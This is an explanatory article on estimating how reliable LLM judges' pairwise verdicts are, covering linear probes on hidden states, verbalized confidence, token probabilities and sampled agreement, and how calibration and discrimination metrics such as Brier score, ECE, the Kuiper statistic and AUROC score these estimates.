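# Linear probes for estimating the confidence of LLM judges in pairwise comparisons

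## LLM judges, hidden states and the question a probe answers

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a request and two answers, and chooses one as better. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and produce training data because human graders are slow and expensive. A verdict alone doesn't indicate how likely it is to be right. One way to estimate that probability is with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers the judge computes internally as input.

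In an invented example, a shop cuts the price of an €80 coat by 25 percent, then raises the new price by 25 percent, and a user asks what the coat costs now. Answer A gives €75 in a single line. Answer B gives €80 on the grounds that the two changes cancel out, and runs to several tidy paragraphs under a heading. The cut brings the coat down to €60 and the rise adds €15, so A is correct, but the judge picks B.

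### What a judge receives and emits

The judge's input is one long text containing instructions, the user's request and the two answers, marked A and B. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) is the central study of probes as a source of confidence for judges. Its prompts instruct the judge to reason in writing before it decides, to put any doubt into words, and to ignore the length and order of the answers. The form of the verdict depends on the judge. Judges built on Meta's Llama models give only a letter, A or B. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen models score each answer from 0 to 10, and the higher score decides; for the coat, such a judge might give A 6.5 and B 8. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B picks a point on a five-point scale from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". A verdict on that scale is right if it ranks the correct answer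 higher, so a tie never counts as right.

When an LLM judge scores one answer 1.5 points above another, the gap describes how much better that answer is supposed to be. Scores and scale points are easy to mistake for confidence, but a judge can be wrong even when the lead is large.

Some judges write no reasoning. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for a single choice and compare the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as its next word.

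### Why an unmarked error matters

LLM judges vary a great deal in accuracy, even from one kind of task to the next, but their verdicts look the same whether or not they are reliable. In tests by Radharapu and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge was right on 95.6% of mathematics pairs but only 67.3% of coding pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was right on 50.8% of the coding pairs, about what guessing would achieve.

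Averaging a judge's verdicts into a score does not cancel out the errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the simpler case of a judge that marks single answers as correct or incorrect. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A model with true accuracy θ then has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.6θ. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so the 40-point gap between them shrinks to 24. Scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

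That distortion preserves the order of the models if the judge makes the same errors with every model, but judges often make different errors with different models. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fits a ranking model to the same comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn chat questions, with and without terms for the judge's biases. The correction shifts the language models' estimated abilities substantially, and in different directions for different models. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would only estimate the distorted ranking more precisely.

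Training on wrong verdicts can do worse damage. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used a judge's verdicts as labels for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model towards the preferred answer in each pair and away from the other. Their hardest pairs came from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one. The judge was right on only 53% of these pairs. A small model trained on its verdicts favoured the better answer in 46.3% of 80 test pairs, against 82.5% for the same model trained on the benchmark's own labels. LLMBar is an extreme case. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the corresponding figures were 90.6% and 96.0%.

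If each verdict came with a probability, developers could send doubtful comparisons to a person or a more expensive judge, and give them less weight in training. These are the uses Radharapu and colleagues have in mind. Asking the judge to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because judges tend to be overconfident.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, a small neural network called an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that after layer ℓ

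h_ℓ = (the token's initial vector) + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added).

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it, while the stream itself does no processing. The value of the sum at one layer, for one token, is called a hidden state or an activation. It is a vector, with a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B, an older model of modest size, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If it judged a comparison 1,000 tokens long, it would compute 32,000 hidden states.

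A probe for a judge usually needs only one or two of these vectors, and the choice of token matters. These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state in the middle of answer A can't contain information about answer B. At the end of the text, attention can combine information from the request, both answers and any reasoning the judge has written. Radharapu and colleagues therefore use the hidden state at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram use the position where the model computes its verdict.

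An LLM judge uses thousands of numbers in its hidden state to choose between "A" and "B", but the user sees only the verdict. The reason to probe the hidden state is that some of the information missing from the output may bear on whether the verdict is right.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer, they trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the image's category from that layer's activations h, without changing the network itself. (The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.) They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe can also test for properties other than the category the network was trained to predict, as long as labels for them are available.

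With only two outcomes to tell apart, the probe reduces to a single score:

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Suppose that hidden states had three entries and that the judge's state after its verdict on the coat was h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Suppose also that training had produced w = (0.1, 0.3, −0.2) and b = 0.55. The score is then

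0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) + (−0.2) × 0.5 + 0.55 = 0.35.

Radharapu and colleagues use the score as the probability. They fit the weights so that the score is near 1 for right verdicts and near 0 for wrong ones, and clip any score outside that range. Under this method, the judge's choice of B has a 35% chance of being right. Maiya and colleagues use the more common method of passing the score through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps a score of zero to 0.5, large positive scores to nearly 1 and large negative scores to nearly 0.

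A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 entries has 4,097 parameters to fit, compared with billions in the judge. The probe is deliberately restricted to a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer from other information in the hidden state. A linear probe can succeed only if the information it needs already lies along some direction in that state.

### Is the verdict right, or which answer is better?

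The formula does not specify what the probe predicts, and papers on LLM judges have used it for two targets. A correctness probe predicts whether the judge's verdict matches the label. In the coat example, its training target is 0 because the judge chose B and the label is A. A preference probe predicts which answer the label favours, regardless of the judge's verdict, so its target in the same example is A. Radharapu and colleagues train a correctness probe, while Maiya and colleagues train preference probes, as do Mukherjee and Sitaram.

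A preference probe estimates the probability p that A is the better answer. The confidence in the judge's verdict is then p if the judge chose A and 1 − p if it chose B. For the same hidden state as before, a preference probe with w = (0.5, 0.2, −0.4) and b = 0.2 gives a score of 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so p = σ(0.8), which is about 0.69. The judge chose B, so the confidence in its verdict is about 0.31. A value below one half means that the probe gives the other answer a higher probability, and a user who trusts the probe more than the judge could reverse the verdict.

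The conversion also works in the other direction. With two possible verdicts and no ties, a 35% chance that B is right means a 65% chance that A is. The two probes are still not interchangeable, because a hidden state could support one well and the other badly. For example, a hidden state might have one entry that is positive when A is the better answer and negative when B is, and another that is positive when the judge is about to choose A and negative when it is about to choose B. A preference probe needs only the first entry. Correctness depends on whether the two signs agree, which no weighted sum of the signs can express. (This is the "exclusive or" problem, the textbook example of something a linear classifier cannot learn.) A linear correctness probe therefore needs a signal that the verdict is unreliable whichever answer the judge chose, such as a trace of doubt or of a hard question.

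The correctness probe also depends more on its judge. If a developer changes the instructions so that the judge now picks A for the coat, the correctness target flips from 0 to 1, but the preference target doesn't change.

### What counts as right

Both probes learn from labels, which come from two sources. For mathematics, code and factual questions, an answer key or automatic test usually supplies the label, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. The training data of Radharapu and colleagues include 12,700 such pairs, which they call correctness data, from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each short story in ROCStories, one of the datasets Maiya and colleagues use, comes with two endings, and the correct answer is the one more consistent with the story.

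Open-ended chat requests have no answer key. If a user asks for a toast to a retiring colleague, the label records which of two toasts a person preferred, and a verdict is right if it matches that choice. Radharapu and colleagues use 10,200 pairs labeled this way, with answers from 20 models in 121 languages. For MT-Bench, Maiya and colleagues use the majority vote of several people as the label. A confidence of 0.7 is therefore an estimated 70% chance that the verdict matches the human choice. Mukherjee and Sitaram treat human labels as a noisy target because annotators disagree with one another.

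A single confidence estimate can mix the two meanings. Radharapu and colleagues train each probe on 2,000 examples with answer keys and 2,000 with human choices, so the same weights must predict both mathematical correctness and which chat responses people prefer. It is not clear that one direction in the hidden state should predict both.

### From truthfulness to judges

Both targets have precedents in work on whether language models can tell what they know. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly (IK stands for "I know"). For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the share of correct ones as the target. An extra output attached to the model gave the estimate at the question's last token. P(IK) is therefore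 an estimate of correctness made before there is an answer to check. The training changed the entire model as well as the extra output, so P(IK) is a forerunner of the linear probe rather than an example of one. The estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often much too low on arithmetic, code and story completion, which the training had not covered. They also concede that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

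The preference probe builds on work that probed whether statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without using labels or changing the model. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and took the hidden state for each version. They then fitted a linear probe with a logistic output so that the two probabilities of being true added up to 1 and were not both one half. The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, against 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for their bias towards one answer. In another experiment, they put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. The output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in that model, the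 hidden states still separated true from false when the output had become less reliable.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on labelled statements and tested it on topics it had not seen in training. It distinguished true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so the result does not show that a linear probe would have been enough.

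In March 2025, Maiya and colleagues adapted the paired prompts of Burns and colleagues to judging. They ended one copy of the comparison with "Choice 1" and the other with "Choice 2", and applied the probe to the difference between the two hidden states. In December 2025, Radharapu and colleagues reported correctness probes for judges that reason before they decide. Mukherjee and Sitaram reported preference probes for 50 judges in September 2026.

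## How confidence estimates are scored

Scoring confidence estimates takes many verdicts, because a single verdict is either right or wrong and can't show whether a confidence of 0.7 was accurate. The scores measure two properties, calibration and discrimination, and an estimator can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. For example, about 70% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 should match their labels. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones.

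Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, of which seven are right (a base rate of 0.7), and three estimators, A, B and C, each assign a confidence to every verdict. Estimator A always gives 0.7. Estimator B gives 0.95 to the right verdicts and 0.85 to the wrong ones. Estimator C is more like a real method and usually, but not always, gives right verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones.

| Verdict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
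|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Estimator A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Estimator B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Estimator C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In the formulas below, n is the number of verdicts, cᵢ is the confidence in verdict i, and zᵢ is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

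### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)².

Estimator A is off by 0.3 on seven verdicts and by 0.7 on three, so its score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Estimator B is off by 0.05 on the right verdicts but by 0.85 on the wrong ones, and scores 0.2185. Estimator C scores 0.15.

An estimator can't improve its expected Brier score by giving anything other than the true probability. If a verdict has probability p of being right and the estimator gives c, the expected penalty is

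p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when c = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Radharapu and colleagues also use the Brier score to train their probe.

Its weakness is that it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Estimators A and B score almost the same for opposite reasons. When the confidences take only a few distinct values, the score splits exactly into three parts:

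Brier = (miscalibration) − (separation) + a(1 − a),

where a is the judge's accuracy. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each confidence value and the accuracy of the verdicts that received it. Separation is the average squared gap between those accuracies and a. Estimator A gets 0 − 0 + 0.21, and estimator B gets 0.2185 − 0.21 + 0.21. B separates right from wrong perfectly, but its miscalibration costs slightly more than the separation earns.

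The last term depends only on the judge. If the judge is right 95% of the time, an estimator that always gives 0.95 has a Brier score of about 0.05. That looks much better than estimator C's 0.15, even though a constant estimate can't distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It groups the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

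ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Radharapu and colleagues use bins 0.1 wide. Estimator A's verdicts all fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Estimator B's verdicts fall into two bins. Accuracy and average confidence differ by 0.05 in the bin with its seven right verdicts and by 0.85 in the bin with its three wrong ones. Weighting each difference by the bin's share of the verdicts gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

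With bins 0.2 wide, all ten of estimator B's confidences fall into the same bin. Average confidence is 0.92 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE drops to 0.22 even though the estimator hasn't changed. Underconfidence on the right verdicts cancels some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that too few bins can understate the error for this reason.

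Narrow bins can instead overstate the error. Estimator C has an ECE of 0.26 with bins of 0.1, 0.08 with bins of 0.2, and 0 with a single bin. Most of the 0.26 comes from bins that hold one or two verdicts. The bin around 0.55 contains one verdict, so its accuracy must be 0 or 1, and the gap would be about one half even if 0.55 were the correct probability. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can overestimate the true error, and that the number of bins that gives the least bias changes with the sample size.

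Larger test sets reduce this noise but don't remove it. JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks Radharapu and colleagues use to test their probes, has 620 pairs. If the confidences were spread evenly across ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated estimator would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 by chance. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) also object to the free choice of bins because it lets an analyst fudge the result, deliberately or not.

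### The Kuiper statistic

Radharapu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. It sorts the verdicts from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence:

T_k = (1/n) Σ_{j=1}^{k} w_j (z_j − c_j), with T₀ = 0,

Kuiper = (highest T_k) − (lowest T_k).

In the unweighted version that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues analyze, every w_j is 1. Overconfidence lowers the total, underconfidence raises it, and chance errors tend to cancel. The statistic equals the largest net miscalibration over any unbroken stretch of the sorted list, so it can be small for an estimator that alternates between too high and too low over short stretches.

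Radharapu and colleagues set w_j = c_j, so each verdict counts in proportion to its confidence. For estimator B, the three wrong verdicts come first. Each lowers the total by 0.85 × 0.85/10, or about 0.072, so the total is −0.217 after all three. The seven right verdicts then raise it to −0.184. The total ranges from −0.217 to its starting value of 0, so the Kuiper statistic is 0.217.

The score weights each gap by confidence because a developer would keep only the confident verdicts, so errors at high confidence matter more. A gap of 0.2 contributes 0.18 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.06 at 0.3.

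This means the statistic barely penalizes underconfidence. An estimator that gave 0.1 to all ten verdicts would have an ECE of 0.6 but a weighted Kuiper statistic of only about 0.06. One that always gave 0 would get a perfect Kuiper score of 0, because every weight would be zero. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, and under that version the constant 0.1 scores at least 0.6. Radharapu and colleagues use the more lenient version, in which verdicts whose probe score they clip to 0 don't count at all. They also report ECE, which doesn't have this flaw.

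Estimator A gives ten equal confidences, so sorting doesn't determine their order. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues order such ties at random. Depending on the shuffle, the weighted statistic for estimator A ranges from 0.06 to 0.15, although its ECE is 0. These nonzero values are small-sample noise. With 620 verdicts and a well-calibrated constant confidence of 0.7, the statistic would average about 0.02.

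### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is easiest to understand as a bet. Draw one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong).

Pairing each of the seven right verdicts with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. Estimator B gives the right verdict higher confidence in all 21, so its AUROC is 1. Estimator A gives both verdicts the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Estimator C gives the right verdict higher confidence in 17 pairs and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 17.5/21 = 0.83.

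AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Dividing all of estimator B's confidences by ten would leave its AUROC at 1, even though B would then give confidences below 0.1 to verdicts that are always right.

An estimator can also achieve a high AUROC by detecting hard questions rather than bad answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. An estimator given only each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

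The same thing could easily happen with judges. The Qwen judge, for example, had an accuracy of 0.956 on mathematics and 0.673 on coding. On an equal mix of the two, an estimator whose confidence in each verdict was just the judge's accuracy in that subject would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of about 0.73, but its AUROC within either subject would be 0.5. An AUROC pooled over several kinds of task is therefore weak evidence that an estimator can find the errors within any of them.

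### Why a perfectly calibrated constant is useless

| Score | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ECE, bins of 0.1 (lower is better) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Weighted Kuiper (lower is better) | 0.06–0.15 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |

A developer who looked only at ECE would choose estimator A, which gives every verdict the same confidence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a constant estimate equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated on that dataset but carries no information about individual answers. They add that calibration depends on both the estimator and the dataset. If the judge were given easier comparisons and got 95% of them right, estimator A would be off by 0.25, even though its estimates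 hadn't changed.

Always predicting the base rate can give a better calibration score than reporting the exact probability of each outcome. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that the expected error from predicting the base rate is no higher under any calibration measure known before that work. Exact probabilities vary from case to case, so fewer cases share each predicted value and chance averages out less.

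Miscalibration is also much easier to repair than poor discrimination. With some labelled verdicts, a developer could find that the judge is always right when estimator B gives 0.95 and always wrong when it gives 0.85, and replace those values with 1 and 0. Every score would then be perfect, at least on similar data. No such replacement can help estimator A, because it gives the same number to right and wrong verdicts.

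### Thresholds and the risk-coverage curve

Sorting verdicts usually means choosing a threshold, keeping the verdicts at or above it and sending the rest elsewhere.

| Threshold | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none kept | 7 kept, 7 right (100%) | 2 kept, 2 right (100%) |
| 0.8 | none kept | 10 kept, 7 right (70%) | 4 kept, 4 right (100%) |
| 0.6 | 10 kept, 7 right (70%) | 10 kept, 7 right (70%) | 7 kept, 6 right (86%) |
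| 0.5 | 10 kept, 7 right (70%) | 10 kept, 7 right (70%) | 8 kept, 6 right (75%) |

Any threshold on Estimator A's scores keeps either all of the verdicts or none of them. Estimator B's scores can separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones perfectly, but only with a threshold between its two values. A developer who took B's scores at face value and kept every verdict above 0.8 would expect at least 80% of them to be right, but only 70% would be. Discrimination limits how well any threshold can work, while calibration lets the developer choose a threshold without first testing it on labelled data.

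Coverage is the share of verdicts kept, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. Lowering the threshold one verdict at a time and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the area under this curve as the average of the selective risks at all the steps. The area is 0.30 for estimator A (with ties in random order), 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether they are too high.

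The area has a quirk: a wrong verdict near the top of the ranking raises the risk at every later step. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this gives confident errors too much influence. Its alternative counts the errors kept as a share of all verdicts, including those sent elsewhere. The area under the resulting curve is

(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

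with a again the accuracy. This gives 0.15, 0.045 and 0.08 for estimators A, B and C. For a fixed set of verdicts, then, this area ranks estimators exactly as AUROC does.

When a confidence signal only moderately separates correct answers from errors, reaching high accuracy means discarding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, close to the average the paper found in the literature. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. For a judge with similar numbers, more than half of the correct verdicts would go to human review along with the errors.

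### Comparing judges of different accuracy

Calibration scores are harder to interpret when the judges differ in accuracy. Suppose two judges give every verdict a confidence of 0.95, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%. Their ECEs are 0.25 and 0.05. The second looks far better calibrated because it makes fewer errors, even though neither judge's confidence helps identify which verdicts are wrong.

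*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score has the same problem. If every verdict has confidence q and the judge's accuracy is a, the score is q² + a(1 − 2q), which falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above one half. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it compares the confidences of right verdicts with those of wrong ones. Changing the proportion of right verdicts doesn't affect it as long as the distribution of confidences within each group stays the same.

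One of their remedies is to reweight the verdicts so that both judges have the same effective accuracy. Suppose the original judge uses estimator B, and a second judge is right on nine verdicts out of ten and always has a confidence of 0.95. The raw Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.09, so the second judge seems to have the better confidence estimates. To match the original judge's 70% accuracy, each of the second judge's right verdicts gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and its one wrong verdict gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. Its score rises to 0.27, which reverses the ranking. Unlike the second judge, estimator B lowers its confidence a little when the verdict is wrong.

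Yang and colleagues used two other controls. One kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The other had both models rate the same pool of answers. They applied all three controls to 120 comparisons between small and large models and between models with more and less reasoning, on five question-answering datasets. The model with the better raw ECE kept its lead under every control in only 28.3% of cases. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

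These models were rating answers to questions rather than judging pairs, and the reweighting assumes that a model's confidence on right and wrong answers would stay the same at a different accuracy. The arithmetic still applies to judges. It affects comparisons between judges and between benchmarks, but not a comparison between two estimators on the same verdicts from one judge, because the accuracy is then identical. The eight judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested averaged 85.6% accuracy on RewardBench, which is largely chat comparisons, and 58.3% on coding pairs. For a judge with those accuracies, an estimator that gave 0.9 to every verdict would have an ECE of 0.04 on RewardBench and 0.32 on the coding pairs.

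## Confidence taken from the judge's outputs

A developer can estimate the reliability of a verdict from the judge's outputs alone. The judge can state its confidence, some providers return the probabilities of the verdict tokens, and repeated runs show how often the verdict changes. A probe is worth training only if it improves on these methods, most of which need no labelled data and several of which work with commercial models whose hidden states are inaccessible.

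### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the judge for its confidence, which adds a few tokens to its output. Radharapu and colleagues have the judge follow its verdict with a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the verdict is to be correct. If the judge picks B for the coat and writes 85, its verbalized confidence is 0.85.

The wording of the request for confidence affects the quality of the estimates. Four Llama judges were tested with a 0–1 scale and a 0–100 scale, with and without an instruction to voice doubts in their reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, the weighted Kuiper statistic (lower is better) was 0.26 with the 0–1 scale and without the instruction, and 0.14 with the 0–100 scale and the instruction. But a version of the same model fine-tuned for judging did slightly better without the instruction.

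Verbalized confidence is usually too high, and it can also fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four judges from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, a collection of crowdsourced chat comparisons. The AUROC of verbalized confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 for all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, no better than guessing. Yet in seven of the twelve, its ECE was lower than that of the method they recommend. Verbalized confidence behaved much like estimator A, which was well calibrated on average but did not help find errors.

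Those were older models that gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning first. Results from recent proprietary models are much better. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) extended a standard prompt by warning the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and asking it to argue for both possible verdicts before choosing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the revised prompts cut calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer flagship models kept their accuracy under these prompts, while older ones such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost some. The judges marked single texts as true or false on some criterion, so the result may not fully carry over to pairwise comparisons.

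Pairwise comparisons provide similar evidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a verdict and a probability for each answer, with no explanation. These probabilities had an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. However, about 41% of GPT-6's errors on RewardBench came with a confidence of at least 0.9, as did 68% of the errors by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench.

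### Verdict-token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Just before the judge names its verdict, a developer can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the judge of the coat comparison gives "B" a probability of 0.72 and "A" 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the confidence in B is 0.9. The verdict margin, which is the difference between the two rescaled probabilities, is 0.8. It contains the same information as the confidence, which equals (1 + margin)/2.

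When a judge answers at once, getting the probability of its verdict token takes no computation beyond producing the verdict. But if the judge writes its reasoning first and ends with "so B is the better answer", the verdict token is almost certain to be "B", however bad the argument was. The probability then mostly measures whether the verdict follows from the text before it.

In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found an extreme case of this in judges that check a claim against a source document and return their analysis as JSON. For GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99.4% of the verdict-token probabilities were above 0.999, and the probabilities had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.52 on three public benchmarks. For three sizes of Qwen3.5, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so the judge tended to give its errors higher probabilities than its correct verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities did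 better on in-house checks at the job-search company Indeed, where the three work, with an AUROC of 0.91 for whether an attribution was present and 0.60 for whether a text promised too much.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated probabilities on 490 pairs. To get the stated probabilities, Landesberg asked the judge how likely answer A was to be better than answer B. Landesberg then sorted the pairs into five bins by stated probability and checked how often A was the better answer in each bin.

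| Probability that A is better | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities, counting each bin equally. Most of the token probabilities fell into the two outer bins, which have some of the largest gaps, so weighting bins by size would probably increase their average gap. The stated probabilities were flawed too, since A was the better answer less often in the 0.6–0.8 bin than in the bin below it.

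Another problem is that some models don't return token probabilities. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. Qi and colleagues note that OpenAI's reasoning models don't return them when reasoning is on. For judges that reason, token probabilities are therefore available mainly from open-weight models, which are also the models a developer can probe.

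### Contradictions in the written reasoning

The reasoning itself can reveal an error that the verdict token hides. A judge might work out that the coat costs €60 + €15 = €75 and then pick B anyway, with a token probability close to 1. Qi and colleagues designed VERDI to catch such contradictions. They tell the judge to list the claims it has to check, compare each with the source document, and combine the results into a verdict. A program then computes three numbers from the text:

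- the share of reasoning steps whose conclusions agree with the verdict
- the share of claims that point in the majority direction
- the share of quoted passages that really appear in the source, weighted by length.

A logistic regression combines these with four simple counts, such as the number of hedging words, to estimate confidence. Its AUROC on the three public benchmarks was between 0.72 and 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini, and between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 models. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, but like a probe, it needs labelled verdicts for fitting. It also depends on reasoning that breaks down into checkable claims. On the check for texts that promise too much, where the reasoning had less structure, its AUROC was 0.46. The tests involved single claims, and a comparison of two toasts for a retiring colleague would involve far fewer facts to check.

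### Sampled agreement

Sampled agreement requires several complete runs of the judge on the same input. The runs differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of picking unlikely ones.

Suppose that ten runs on the coat comparison give seven verdicts for B and three for A. Radharapu and colleagues test two ways of turning these counts into a confidence. Their "majority" variant takes the most common verdict, B, and gives it a confidence of 0.7. They describe the "consistency" variant only as the share of samples that vote for a response. Presumably, it keeps the verdict from one run and uses the share of samples that agree with it as the confidence, which would be 0.7 if that run chose B and 0.3 if it chose A. Majority voting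 can therefore change the verdict as well as the confidence, and with two possible verdicts its confidence is never below one half.

They tried between 5 and 30 samples and temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Calibration was worst at temperature 0, because the runs are then essentially identical and agree completely even when the verdict is wrong. For most judges, it was best at 0.7 and began to worsen at higher temperatures. Using more than ten samples brought little improvement and tended to make the judges more overconfident. They therefore chose ten samples at 0.7, but they don't state which data they used to choose these settings.

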